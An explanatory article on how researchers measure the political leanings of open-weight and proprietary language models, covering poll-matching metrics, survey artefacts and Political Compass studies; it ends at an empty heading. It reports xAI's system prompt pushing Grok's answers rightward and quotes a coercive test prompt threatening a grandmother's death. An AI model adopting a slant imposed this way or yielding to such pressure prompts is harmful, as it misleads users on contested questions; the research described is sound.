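# Political and cultural leanings of open-weight and proprietary language models

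## Open-weight models, proprietary models and what it means for a model to lean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them about taxes, abortion and immigration. Their answers tend to favour some political and moral views over others. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, noted that researchers who gave models political quizzes generally got left-libertarian answers, meaning left of centre on economics and permissive on social questions.

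Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. It is harder than it looks to establish whether the downloadable models lean less, partly because people use "open" and "neutral" in several senses.

### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each of its simple calculating units influences the next. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Someone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help.

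An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer publishes the training data. A proprietary, or closed, model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's service.

A downloaded copy of a model doesn't change, so a researcher can give it the same questionnaire two years later and, with the same software and settings, expect nearly the same answers. The researcher can also see the probabilities behind an answer. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it prints one. On a fixed-choice question, where the model must pick a listed option, it might assign 55% to "agree" and 40% to "disagree", but a single printed answer would not show how close the two were.

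Proprietary services often withhold token probabilities. For example, *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Anthropic used two models to grade political answers. It could use token probabilities from its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had only the printed output from OpenAI's GPT-5, so it could not fully calibrate the two graders against each other.

Published weights also allow further training. A university can adapt a model to a minority language, and someone else can train it to answer political questions it would otherwise decline. Some companies let customers fine-tune a proprietary model (train it a little further on their own examples) without giving them the weights, so the difference between open-weight and proprietary models here is one of degree.

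The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several levels of access to models, from least to most open. The first is models that outsiders cannot use at all, followed by models available only inside a single app, models that programmers can query through an interface (an API), and models that customers can fine-tune. Next are models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and the most open releases also include the training data and code. Companies and journalists often call all downloadable models "open source", but Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to Llama and does not publish its training code. The missing training data matter more than the licence for studying political leanings, because a researcher who has only the weights can measure a leaning but cannot look up which texts might have produced it.

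### From base model to chat model

Developers build a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the final weights. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which for the larger Olmo 3 model came to about 5.5 trillion tokens. Shorter rounds of training on selected material followed, producing a base model. A base model only continues text, so it may well respond to a survey question with another survey question.

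Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which answers users. The developer trains it on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then by rewarding good outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Many developers also reward answers that human raters prefer. Some use answers written by another company's model as examples, a form of distillation. For the larger Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. People's ideas of a good answer influence the model most directly during post-training, though the pretraining documents also contain plenty of political opinion.

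A developer can publish a model's final weights without publishing those from earlier stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues noted that the Chinese company Alibaba had not released the base model for Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model. Researchers can test the chat version for political leanings but have no earlier version to compare it with.

### A service is more than a model

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a service that combines several models with a chat window, web search and content processing. A service may also have filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and it usually has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users often cannot see the system prompt, though some companies publish theirs. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) notes that the system prompt can substantially affect Claude's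 political answers. Anthropic updates that prompt regularly.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed in 2025 how large the effect can be. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* describes the method and some of the answers. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May prompt declined to answer, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". In July, after xAI had instructed it to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left had been more violent.

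By 11 July, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. A version for businesses, without those instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's. According to The Decoder's description of the test, the reporters changed only the instructions, so retraining cannot explain the shifts.

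A researcher who downloads Llama and compares it with ChatGPT is therefore comparing bare weights with a finished product. Querying the proprietary model through its API usually avoids the chat app's system prompt, but other differences remain. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) warned in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* that a provider's restrictions on sensitive topics can affect results without the researcher seeing them. They added that many commercial APIs do not guarantee the same answer to the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero. The provider can also change the service for every customer at once, so a study from March may describe a version that no longer exists in June.

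In its comparison of six models, Anthropic tested its two Claude models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without them. It acknowledged that such differences might affect the scores. Llama 4, the open-weight model, was among those given a prompt, so it is not safe to assume that a published study tested an open-weight model without one.

### Who counts as open

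The terms "open-weight" and "proprietary" describe how a model is released, and one developer may release both kinds. Google sells access to Gemini and publishes the weights of its Gemma models. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5, and in August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. A difference between open-weight and proprietary models is therefore not simply a difference between two sets of companies.

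Studies also mislabel models. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) audited 26 models, 13 "open" ones with publicly available weights and 13 "closed" ones available only through an API. It classed MiniMax-01, from the Chinese company MiniMax, as closed. But the developer's technical report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), announces the public release of the weights, and MiniMax (2025) said in a post dated 15 January 2025 that it had published the complete weights of both models in the series. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* entry links to a download page for the text model.

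MiniMax-01 was an open-weight model, so the correct split is 14 open and 12 closed. Sakhawat and colleagues probably mislabeled it because MiniMax also sold access to it through an API. They were also inconsistent about Mistral, giving "mistral-medium" as an example of an open-weight model in their text but listing mistral-medium-3 as closed. One or two wrong labels among 26 will rarely reverse a large difference, but they can matter when the difference is small or one model is an outlier.

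They also queried all 26 models, including the open-weight ones, through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. This kept the interface the same for every model, but it gave up the main advantage of open weights, which is that researchers can control their own copy of a model.

### Leaning, and neutral by what standard

A model leans when its answers consistently favour one political or cultural position over its rivals, relative to a stated reference point. A single odd reply is not a leaning, so careful studies repeat their questions. A model can lean in this sense without believing anything. Most of the difficulty with this definition concerns the reference point.

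In a hypothetical country with two parties of equal size, a survey asks whether the government should do more to reduce the gap between rich and poor. The options are "agree", "neither" and "disagree", scored +1, 0 and −1, with agreement as the left-wing answer. Among the left party's voters, 90% agree, 5% choose neither and 5% disagree, an average of +0.85. Among the right party's voters, 40% agree, 15% choose neither and 45% disagree, an average of −0.05. Among the public as a whole, 65% therefore agree, 10% choose neither and 25% disagree, an average of +0.40.

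| Model's answers over many runs | Average | Against the midpoint of the scale (0) | Against the national public (+0.40) | Against both parties' voters (+0.85 and −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neither" | 0 | Neutral | 0.40 to the right | Much closer to the right party |
| Always "agree" | +1 | 1.00 to the left | 0.60 to the left | Much closer to the left party |
| 65% "agree", 10% "neither", 25% "disagree" | +0.40 | 0.40 to the left | Neutral | Equally far from each |

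Measured from the scale's midpoint, the model that always answers "neither" has no lean and the model that mirrors the public leans left. But the "neither" model is to the right of the country and almost exactly where the right party's voters are. Comparisons with the national public also depend on whether they use its average or its most common answer. A model that always agrees gives the country's most common answer, so a researcher who compared only the most common answers would find no slant in it. The last two columns can also differ. If the left party had 60% of the voters, the public's average would rise to +0.49 while the point halfway between the parties stayed at +0.40.

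Equal treatment of opposed requests is a different kind of standard, and the table doesn't show whether a model meets it. Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the two requests in each pair come from opposite political sides. In the invented case, one user would ask for an essay in favour of more redistribution and another for an essay against it. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. It could pass or fail this test whether it always ticks "agree" or always ticks "neither".

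OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) goes further, counting it as bias when a model presents a political opinion as its own, whichever side the opinion favours. It also counts one-sided coverage and declining a political question without good reason. This standard fits poorly with surveys. Asked the redistribution question, a model that met the standard would presumably set out both cases and choose neither side, and a survey researcher might have to record that as a refusal, a reply that takes no position or gives no usable answer. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow range of everyday use. Both companies are grading their own products by standards they wrote, which is a reason for some caution about the scores, though less about the definitions.

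Another approach is to ask people whether a model's answers are fair or slanted. Stray proposes that the best default answer to a controversial question is the one that equal shares of each side say fairly includes their view, with that share as high as possible. Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users whether they perceived a slant, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. These methods give weight to the views of the people concerned, but someone must first decide who the sides are and which views are too marginal to include. Approval is also limited because partisans tend to see even careful, balanced coverage of a heated topic as biased. Stray acknowledges that on the war in Gaza, the best attainable answer might win approval from only 20% of each side.

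Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Standards for judging it measure different things, so the same model can be neutral by one and slanted by another. Most also assume a particular country's politics. Anthropic tested mainly American political topics, and OpenAI began with American English, so "left" in their results means left in the United States.

### Choosing a model to process public input

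A government office that has received 20,000 comments on a proposed rule might use a model to sort and summarise them. If the summaries understate one side's objections, officials may never find out. With an open-weight model, the office can record which version it used, keep the comments on its own machines, and let a critic run the same comments through the same weights a year later. With a proprietary service, the office depends on the provider to keep the old version available and unchanged.

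This control requires hardware that can run the model. Salgado and colleagues estimate that even a small model, Qwen-8B, needs about 8 gigabytes of memory to load its weights. MiniMax designed its 456-billion-parameter model around a machine with up to eight specialised processors and 640 gigabytes of memory. An office without such equipment may rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, and must then check which version and which system prompt the host is running.

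The downloaded model doesn't change, so if it slants its summaries, it will keep doing so for as long as the office uses it. If the developer later corrects the slant, the office will have to install the new weights and test them again before the correction takes effect.

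## Matching a model's answers to opinion polls

Researchers can compare a model's views with the public's by asking it questions that pollsters have already put to people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used test of this kind, called OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns and abortion to privacy and driverless cars. Pew publishes each respondent's answers together with age, income, religion and party, so a researcher can compare a model with the whole public or with any of 60 groups within it. However, a model released in 2026 would be compared with answers that Americans gave five to nine years earlier.

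### From a poll question to a score

One Pew question asks how much people feel they understand about what companies do with their data. The options are "a great deal", "some", "very little" and "nothing". Santurkar and colleagues gave the model each question with its options lettered, and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They ignored all other tokens and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gave A to D probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, they would divide each by the total, 0.80, to get an answer distribution of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15.

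The human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted to correct for people the sample missed. The Wasserstein distance (WD) between the human and model distributions is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, where movement is the share of answers moved times the number of steps along the scale. In an invented example, the public's shares across four options are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the model's are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Matching them requires moving 0.05 of the model's answers three steps, from the fourth option to the first, so the WD is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

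With N options, the distance is at most N − 1, which happens when all the humans are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. The score for a question is therefore 1 − WD/(N − 1), here 1 − 0.15/3 = 0.95. A model's survey alignment is its average score over all the questions, and 1 is a perfect match. The distance counts steps because a model that answers "some" when everybody says "a great deal" is less wrong than one that answers "nothing". Refusals don't fall on this scale, so Santurkar and colleagues left them out and compared them separately. They put answers like "neither" in the middle.

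If a model answers 0.95, 0.05, 0 and 0, its most likely answer is still the public's most common one, but to match the public's distribution, 0.25 of its answers have to move one step, 0.20 two steps and 0.10 three steps. The distance is 0.95 and the score about 0.68. The table adds three more invented models for the same question, with the options numbered 1 to 4 to give an average position.

| Model's answers | Average position (public: 2.00) | Score |
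|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 2.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.50 | 0.83 |

A model can score badly because its answers lean to one side or because they vary less than the public's. The model with the public's shares in reverse order (0.10 to 0.40) scores 0.67. Its answers are as varied as the public's, but they lean a full step towards "nothing". The model that always picks option 2 gets a similar score, 0.73, with the same average as the public but no variety. Too little variety can also create a lean when the most common answer is at one end of the scale, as it does for the model with 0.95 on the first option.

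Researchers look for a model's political lean by comparing how closely its answers match one group's poll answers with how closely they match a rival group's, because a score for one group alone is little evidence of a lean.

### What the 2023 test found

All nine models in the original study were proprietary and came from OpenAI or AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five were trained further on human-written examples or human feedback, which makes them early chat models.

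The base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's chat models shifted towards liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, while AI21's one chat model stayed close to the base models' pattern. No model matched well with people over 65, widowed people or people who often attend religious services. The shift varied by topic. OpenAI's most recent models in the study, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were closer to conservatives on religion.

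The loss of variety in the answers was more dramatic than the political lean. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put over 99% of its probability on one option. Its approval of Joe Biden was also above 99%, far more uniform than that of real Democrats. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's answers with its most common answer, text-davinci-003 closely resembled liberals and moderates, but it matched the full range of their answers poorly. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was.

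*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports nearly the same test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using 1,506 questions, as a baseline for experiments on further training. The two tests' scores by party can be compared, with some caution because the question sets differ slightly.

| Model | Kind | Match with Democrats | Match with Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.804 | 0.805 | −0.001 |
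| davinci | Base | 0.781 | 0.769 | +0.012 |
| text-davinci-002 | Chat | 0.762 | 0.742 | +0.020 |
| text-davinci-003 | Chat | 0.718 | 0.679 | +0.039 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 |

Scores for both parties decrease further down the table, and the gap between them grows. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the match with Republicans drops by 0.090 and the match with Democrats by 0.063, so most of the decline is common to both. GPT-4.1 matches Democrats less closely than ada matched Republicans. Ada probably didn't have the best understanding of American opinion, even though it was the smallest of the nine original models, at 350 million parameters, and had the highest score with all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal.

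### When even answers look like agreement

In the worked example, a model that spreads its answers evenly scores 0.83 without any information about the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argued in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that much of the apparent match between models and social groups arises this way. They put 25 factual questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, most of them open-weight, and later extended the study to Llama 3.

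All the models favored whichever option was labeled "A", especially the smaller ones. To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. If a model picks "A" 99% of the time whatever "A" stands for, averaging produces an even split. The base models' averaged answers were close to even on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no. The chat models' answers varied more from question to question but were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human data, but only 6 of its 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even split.

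They then returned to the Pew surveys and found that models seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread. Low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics have the most even answers in their categories, and people over 65 and widowed people have the least even. Santurkar and colleagues had found these same groups to be the best and worst represented. Three large chat models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not fit the pattern before the answer options were shuffled.

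This is a serious problem for the claim that base models reflect the views of particular groups, and the 2023 profile of base models probably shouldn't count as evidence of a leaning. Its effect on the liberal shift in chat models is less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that the shift could be an artefact of the same biases, but Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with reordered options and reported that the results held. One simple safeguard is to score an imaginary model that gives every option equal probability. If it also matches Democrats better than Republicans, that difference comes from the poll and should be subtracted from any real model's result.

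### Open-weight models before and after tuning

Later studies ran poll questions on open-weight models, often in both base and chat versions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 most contentious OpinionQA questions, and each prompt asked the model to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Southerners or Republicans. An even split across the answer options was on average 0.178 away from the human answers. Two samples of real respondents from the same group were 0.031 apart, which is roughly the best a model could do. With a simple prompt, the base version of Llama-2-7B reached 0.173, closing about 3% of the gap between an even split and that limit. The base version of Llama-3-70B reached 0.138, closing about 27%.

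Training on other Pew surveys reduced Llama-3-70B's mismatch to 0.094, so anyone with the weights and suitable data can correct much of it. Before this extra training, the chat version of Llama-2-7B did worse than the base version because it concentrated its probability on a single answer letter.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found the same loss in newer models. It measured how far the answers of base and chat versions were from the poll results in GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international poll questions, with 0 as a perfect match. From base to chat, the distance rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma-3-12B, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama-3.1-8B. The chat versions were also further from the target on the study's six other datasets, except for Llama on a task about random draws from an urn. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), summarising earlier research, also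 describes human answers as more varied than models' answers, particularly those of tuned models.

The effect of tuning depends on how divided people are on a question. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, by asking them to predict how a described population would answer. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than predicting an even split. It also compared 13 base models with their chat versions on questions sorted by how much the human answers differed. Where people largely agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the chat versions did worse than the base versions above a normalised entropy of about 0.8 (a measure of spread, with 0 for unanimity and 1 for an even split). For a question with two options, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24.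 The public in the worked example is well above this threshold, at 0.92. Most political questions worth asking probably divide people this much, so a chat model is likely to look more one-sided on them than its base version, even if tuning has not moved it left or right.

The results by model in SimBench do not divide neatly between open and closed:

| Model | Kind | Weights | SimBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
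| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat | Closed | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | Closed | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chat | Open | 34.52 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Chat | Open | 28.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Chat | Open | 27.61 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Base | Open | 15.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Base | Open | 13.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | Open | −0.15 |

A proprietary model scored highest, but the proprietary GPT-4.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 were level. Scores differed much more between large and small open-weight models than between the best open-weight and proprietary ones. These scores cover moral dilemmas, personality tests and jokes as well as polls. On OpinionQA alone, the best models scored about 60.

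*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) measured how closely one proprietary model and four open-weight ones matched people's answers on OpinionQA. For people in the American South, Claude 3.5 scored 92.9 out of 100, Qwen2.5-72B 88.9, Llama-3.2-90B 87.1, Mistral Large 84.9 and the much smaller OLMo-2-7B 65.1. OLMo also matched 18-to-29-year-olds better than people over 65, by 68.9 to 62.1, while Claude scored 92.5 and 92.1 for the same groups. A statistical correction raised OLMo's scores for the two age groups to 83.2 and 76.9, but the gap between them only narrowed from 6.8 to 6.3 points.

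SimBench and this last comparison both measure how well a model predicts other people's answers, and more capable models do this better. A model could forecast Republican opinion accurately and still give left-leaning answers when a user asks for its own view, so a high score on either is not evidence that a model is neutral.

### Probabilities, written answers and stated percentages

The original OpinionQA method needs the probability of every answer letter, which open-weight models always provide. Proprietary services return probabilities for only some tokens, or none. In the 2023 test, OpenAI's service returned the 100 most likely tokens and AI21's returned 10. When an answer letter was missing, Santurkar and colleagues assigned it the highest probability it could have had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could get only five tokens from OpenAI, and *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert,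 Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reported a limit of 20.

A researcher who can't see a model's answer probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the written answers, but this is slow. Asking 100 times estimates a true share of 40% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and doing this for all 1,498 questions takes almost 150,000 requests per model. Asking each question once takes far fewer requests but doesn't measure how much the answers vary.

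A chat model's probabilities and its written answers often disagree. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six open-weight chat models 414 OpinionQA questions, ten times each with the options in different orders. They compared the most probable first letter with the option chosen in the written reply, which they identified using a trained classifier. The two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 13.3% for Llama-2-70B. One reason is that a chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or another pleasantry, so the probabilities of the letters at that position mean very little.

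Refusals also contributed to the mismatch between first-token and written answers. The smallest Llama 2 refused about half the questions in writing, though its first-token probabilities could still yield an opinion on each of them. Instructing the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but didn't remove it. Adding an example to the prompt could increase it. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method gave "C" as Llama-2-70B's choice about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with a plain instruction.

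These are 2023 models, and larger ones did better, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current systems. The warning seems to apply more widely, though. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable than first-token choices when the prompt changed, except where the two agreed. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models, giving each model descriptions of real respondents to imitate. They changed the order and labelling of the options and measured how often the answers stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For their largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, and making the model choose from a fixed list scored 0.74. The choice of method affected accuracy considerably when predicting German votes, but only slightly on seven Pew questions.

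It is therefore unsafe to compare open models scored by one method with closed models scored by another. A company might release a model's weights and also sell access to the same model, whose answer probabilities in the worked example are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. A researcher who reads the probabilities from the downloaded copy would get a score of 0.95. A second researcher might query the service once, with the randomness setting at zero, and receive only the most likely answer, option 1. The second researcher would record 1, 0, 0, 0, which scores 0.67. The open version would then appear far more representative than the closed one, although they are the same model. This false gap of 0.28 is nearly twice the largest real gap between any two of the nine models in the 2023 study, for any ideological group.

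Refusals also distort comparisons between open and closed models. An open chat model's first-token probabilities can be scored as an opinion even on a question it would decline in conversation, while a closed model's written refusal is scored as a refusal. The open model would then look more opinionated because of the method.

A third method is to ask the model to state percentages, such as 40% for option A and 30% for option B. This works with any service because it doesn't require access to token probabilities, which is partly why Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used it for a cross-national comparison of open and closed models in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages did much better than token probabilities for every chat model on which they tried both. However, they used stated percentages for chat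 models and token probabilities for base models, so the difference in method may explain part of the chat models' advantage in their results. *Spectrum Tuning* used token probabilities for both kinds of model, so this problem doesn't affect the losses it reports.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's error depended on how it gave its answers. Averaged over OpinionQA and a set of questions about books, the error was 0.204 when GPT-4 stated percentages and 0.237 when it wrote out a sequence of sample answers. The open-weight Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.225 when stating percentages, which was worse than GPT-4's first result but better than its second.

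Stated percentages work well for predicting a poll, but they mostly measure a model's estimates of other people's opinions. The fairest comparison of the models' own leanings uses written answers from both open and closed models, with many repetitions, shuffled options and a separate count of refusals. The open models' probabilities can still help check whether there were enough repetitions.

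## Political orientation tests and voting-advice questionnaires

Many of the claims that chatbots are "left-libertarian" come from orientation tests, questionnaires that turn agreement with a list of statements into a position on political axes. Unlike poll questions, these tests have a built-in centre, so they don't need a human population for comparison. This makes them quick to run, but the results depend heavily on the test's design.

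### Inside the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test, a website launched in 2001, is the orientation test researchers have used most on language models. Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and there is no neutral option. The site then gives two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian).

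The site does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a formula to the resulting coordinates. On 50 sets not used in the fitting, the formula's typical error was about 0.003 points. Eighteen statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies in a free market, affects neither. Switching the answer to one statement from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for economic statements and 0.47 for social ones, so each group as a whole covers about 20 points, the full length of its axis.

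The economic score is noisy because it depends on a few heavily weighted statements. Random answers give economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for social scores.

The social statements are also unbalanced. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine economic statements and right-wing on the other nine, but on the social axis it moves the score one way for 31 statements and the other way for 12. A model that gives the same extreme answer to every statement therefore scores 0 on the economic axis but about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues report that constant strong disagreement gives an authoritarian score, but the direction is probably the reverse, since in their own experiments a prompt that made models more agreeable pushed the social score towards the authoritarian end.

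Other questionnaires use different axes or compare users with political parties. 8 Values gives four scores, covering economics, foreign affairs, state power and social change. SapplyValues gives three and separates cultural progressivism from attitudes to authority. The Compass does not separate them, and Sakhawat and colleagues' audit found that the Compass's social axis mostly tracks cultural progressivism. The Wahl-O-Mat, which Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before elections, has no axes and calculates how far a user agrees with each party, using the parties' own responses to the same statements. Users can choose "neutral" or skip a statement. A high match with the Greens is easier to interpret than a coordinate of −3, but it applies only to one country's parties at one election.

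### What models answer when nobody forces a choice

By February 2024, twelve papers had given the Compass to language models. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed them in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* and found that ten had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. All twelve tested some version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and only three tested any open model, so the early consensus was largely a finding about one family of proprietary models. Nine did no robustness checks beyond repeating the same prompts. In the other three, Jochen Hartmann's team tried five rewritten versions of the test, Fabio Motoki's team shuffled the statements, and Shangbin Feng's team paraphrased both the prompt and the statements.

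Röttger and colleagues then gave the test to ten models from 2023, six open and four proprietary, listing the options without requiring the models to choose one. The four proprietary models, two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave one usable answer in total. Among the open models, two versions of Mistral 7B gave usable answers to 76% and 71% of the statements, Llama 2 13B to 45%, Llama 2 7B to 6.5% and Zephyr to none.

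The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. The model stressed that it could not hold opinions in 95% of them, argued both sides in 63%, argued one side in 22%, and refused to answer at all in only 6%. Most of these replies had political content, but the Compass's answer options could not record it.

More forceful instructions affected the models very differently. The mildest instruction told the model to answer only with the label, and the strongest added that otherwise the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 complied every time. GPT-3.5 gave usable answers to at least 81% of the statements, while GPT-4 gave usable answers to almost none. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A researcher who chose one of these instructions would also have unknowingly chosen which models could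 complete the test.

Small changes of wording also moved the scores. Röttger and colleagues tested Mistral 7B v0.1 and a version of GPT-3.5 with ten near-identical ways of asking for an opinion. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but their scores under two wordings could be further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the Political Compass site's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". It reversed its answer between wordings on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

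In a last experiment, the models were told to write short opinion pieces that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and neither switched the other way on any. Röttger and colleagues describe this as a move towards right-leaning libertarian answers. Given how the Compass works, the models may mostly have become less likely to agree with statements in general. Disagreement seems to be the libertarian answer to most of the social statements. A left-leaning model mostly agrees with left-wing economic statements, so it will look more right-wing if it starts disagreeing with everything.

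These models are obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The advice that Röttger and colleagues drew from them remains more useful. They recommended testing many wordings and limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting in which those opinions were measured.

### Many wordings and a better questionnaire

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, objected to the Compass itself, whose makers have documented little about how they wrote or tested the statements. Some statements are loaded, and others have no obvious politics, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things." Faulborn and colleagues added political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, for a total of 89 statements. They used the original wording of each statement, a rewording and a version reversed to express the opposite political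 view. They asked about each version in ten ways, which made 30 variants per statement, and ran these three times on nine open-weight and two proprietary models.

Another model classified most of the 88,110 answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For left-wing statements, the score B_left is the share of related answers that agree minus the share that disagree, and B_right is the same for right-wing statements. The leaning is (B_right − B_left)/2, which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, B_left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, B_right is −0.2, and its leaning is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so a general tendency to agree cannot produce a leaning by itself.

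No model scored clearly to the right. In all three open-weight families, the chat models were further left than the base models, which scored near zero with wide margins of error. Of the two proprietary models, GPT-4 scored close to the centre and GPT-3.5 well to the left.

The Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's overall leaning compared with the World Values Survey items, and it exaggerated the cultural leaning of three open-weight models. The two questionnaires ranked the eleven models similarly, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 on economics and 0.60 on culture. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.60 means that the questionnaires placed a different model further left in 11 of the 55 possible pairs. In one example of the differences between the questionnaires, GPT-3.5 agreed with the Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support,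 but also with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone.

Scores can also change after release, because anyone can train an open-weight model further. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open-weight chat models on eight datasets, half with political text and half without. Fine-tuning significantly shifted most of the Compass scores, about as often with neutral text as with political text. Prompt wording also often affected the scores, but settings that control randomness made almost no difference. The 8 Values test gave similar results. The paper reports whether the shifts were statistically significant but not how large they were, so readers can't tell a small, reliable shift from a large one. Even so, a score for the official release may not describe a fine-tuned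 copy.

### How large the effects are

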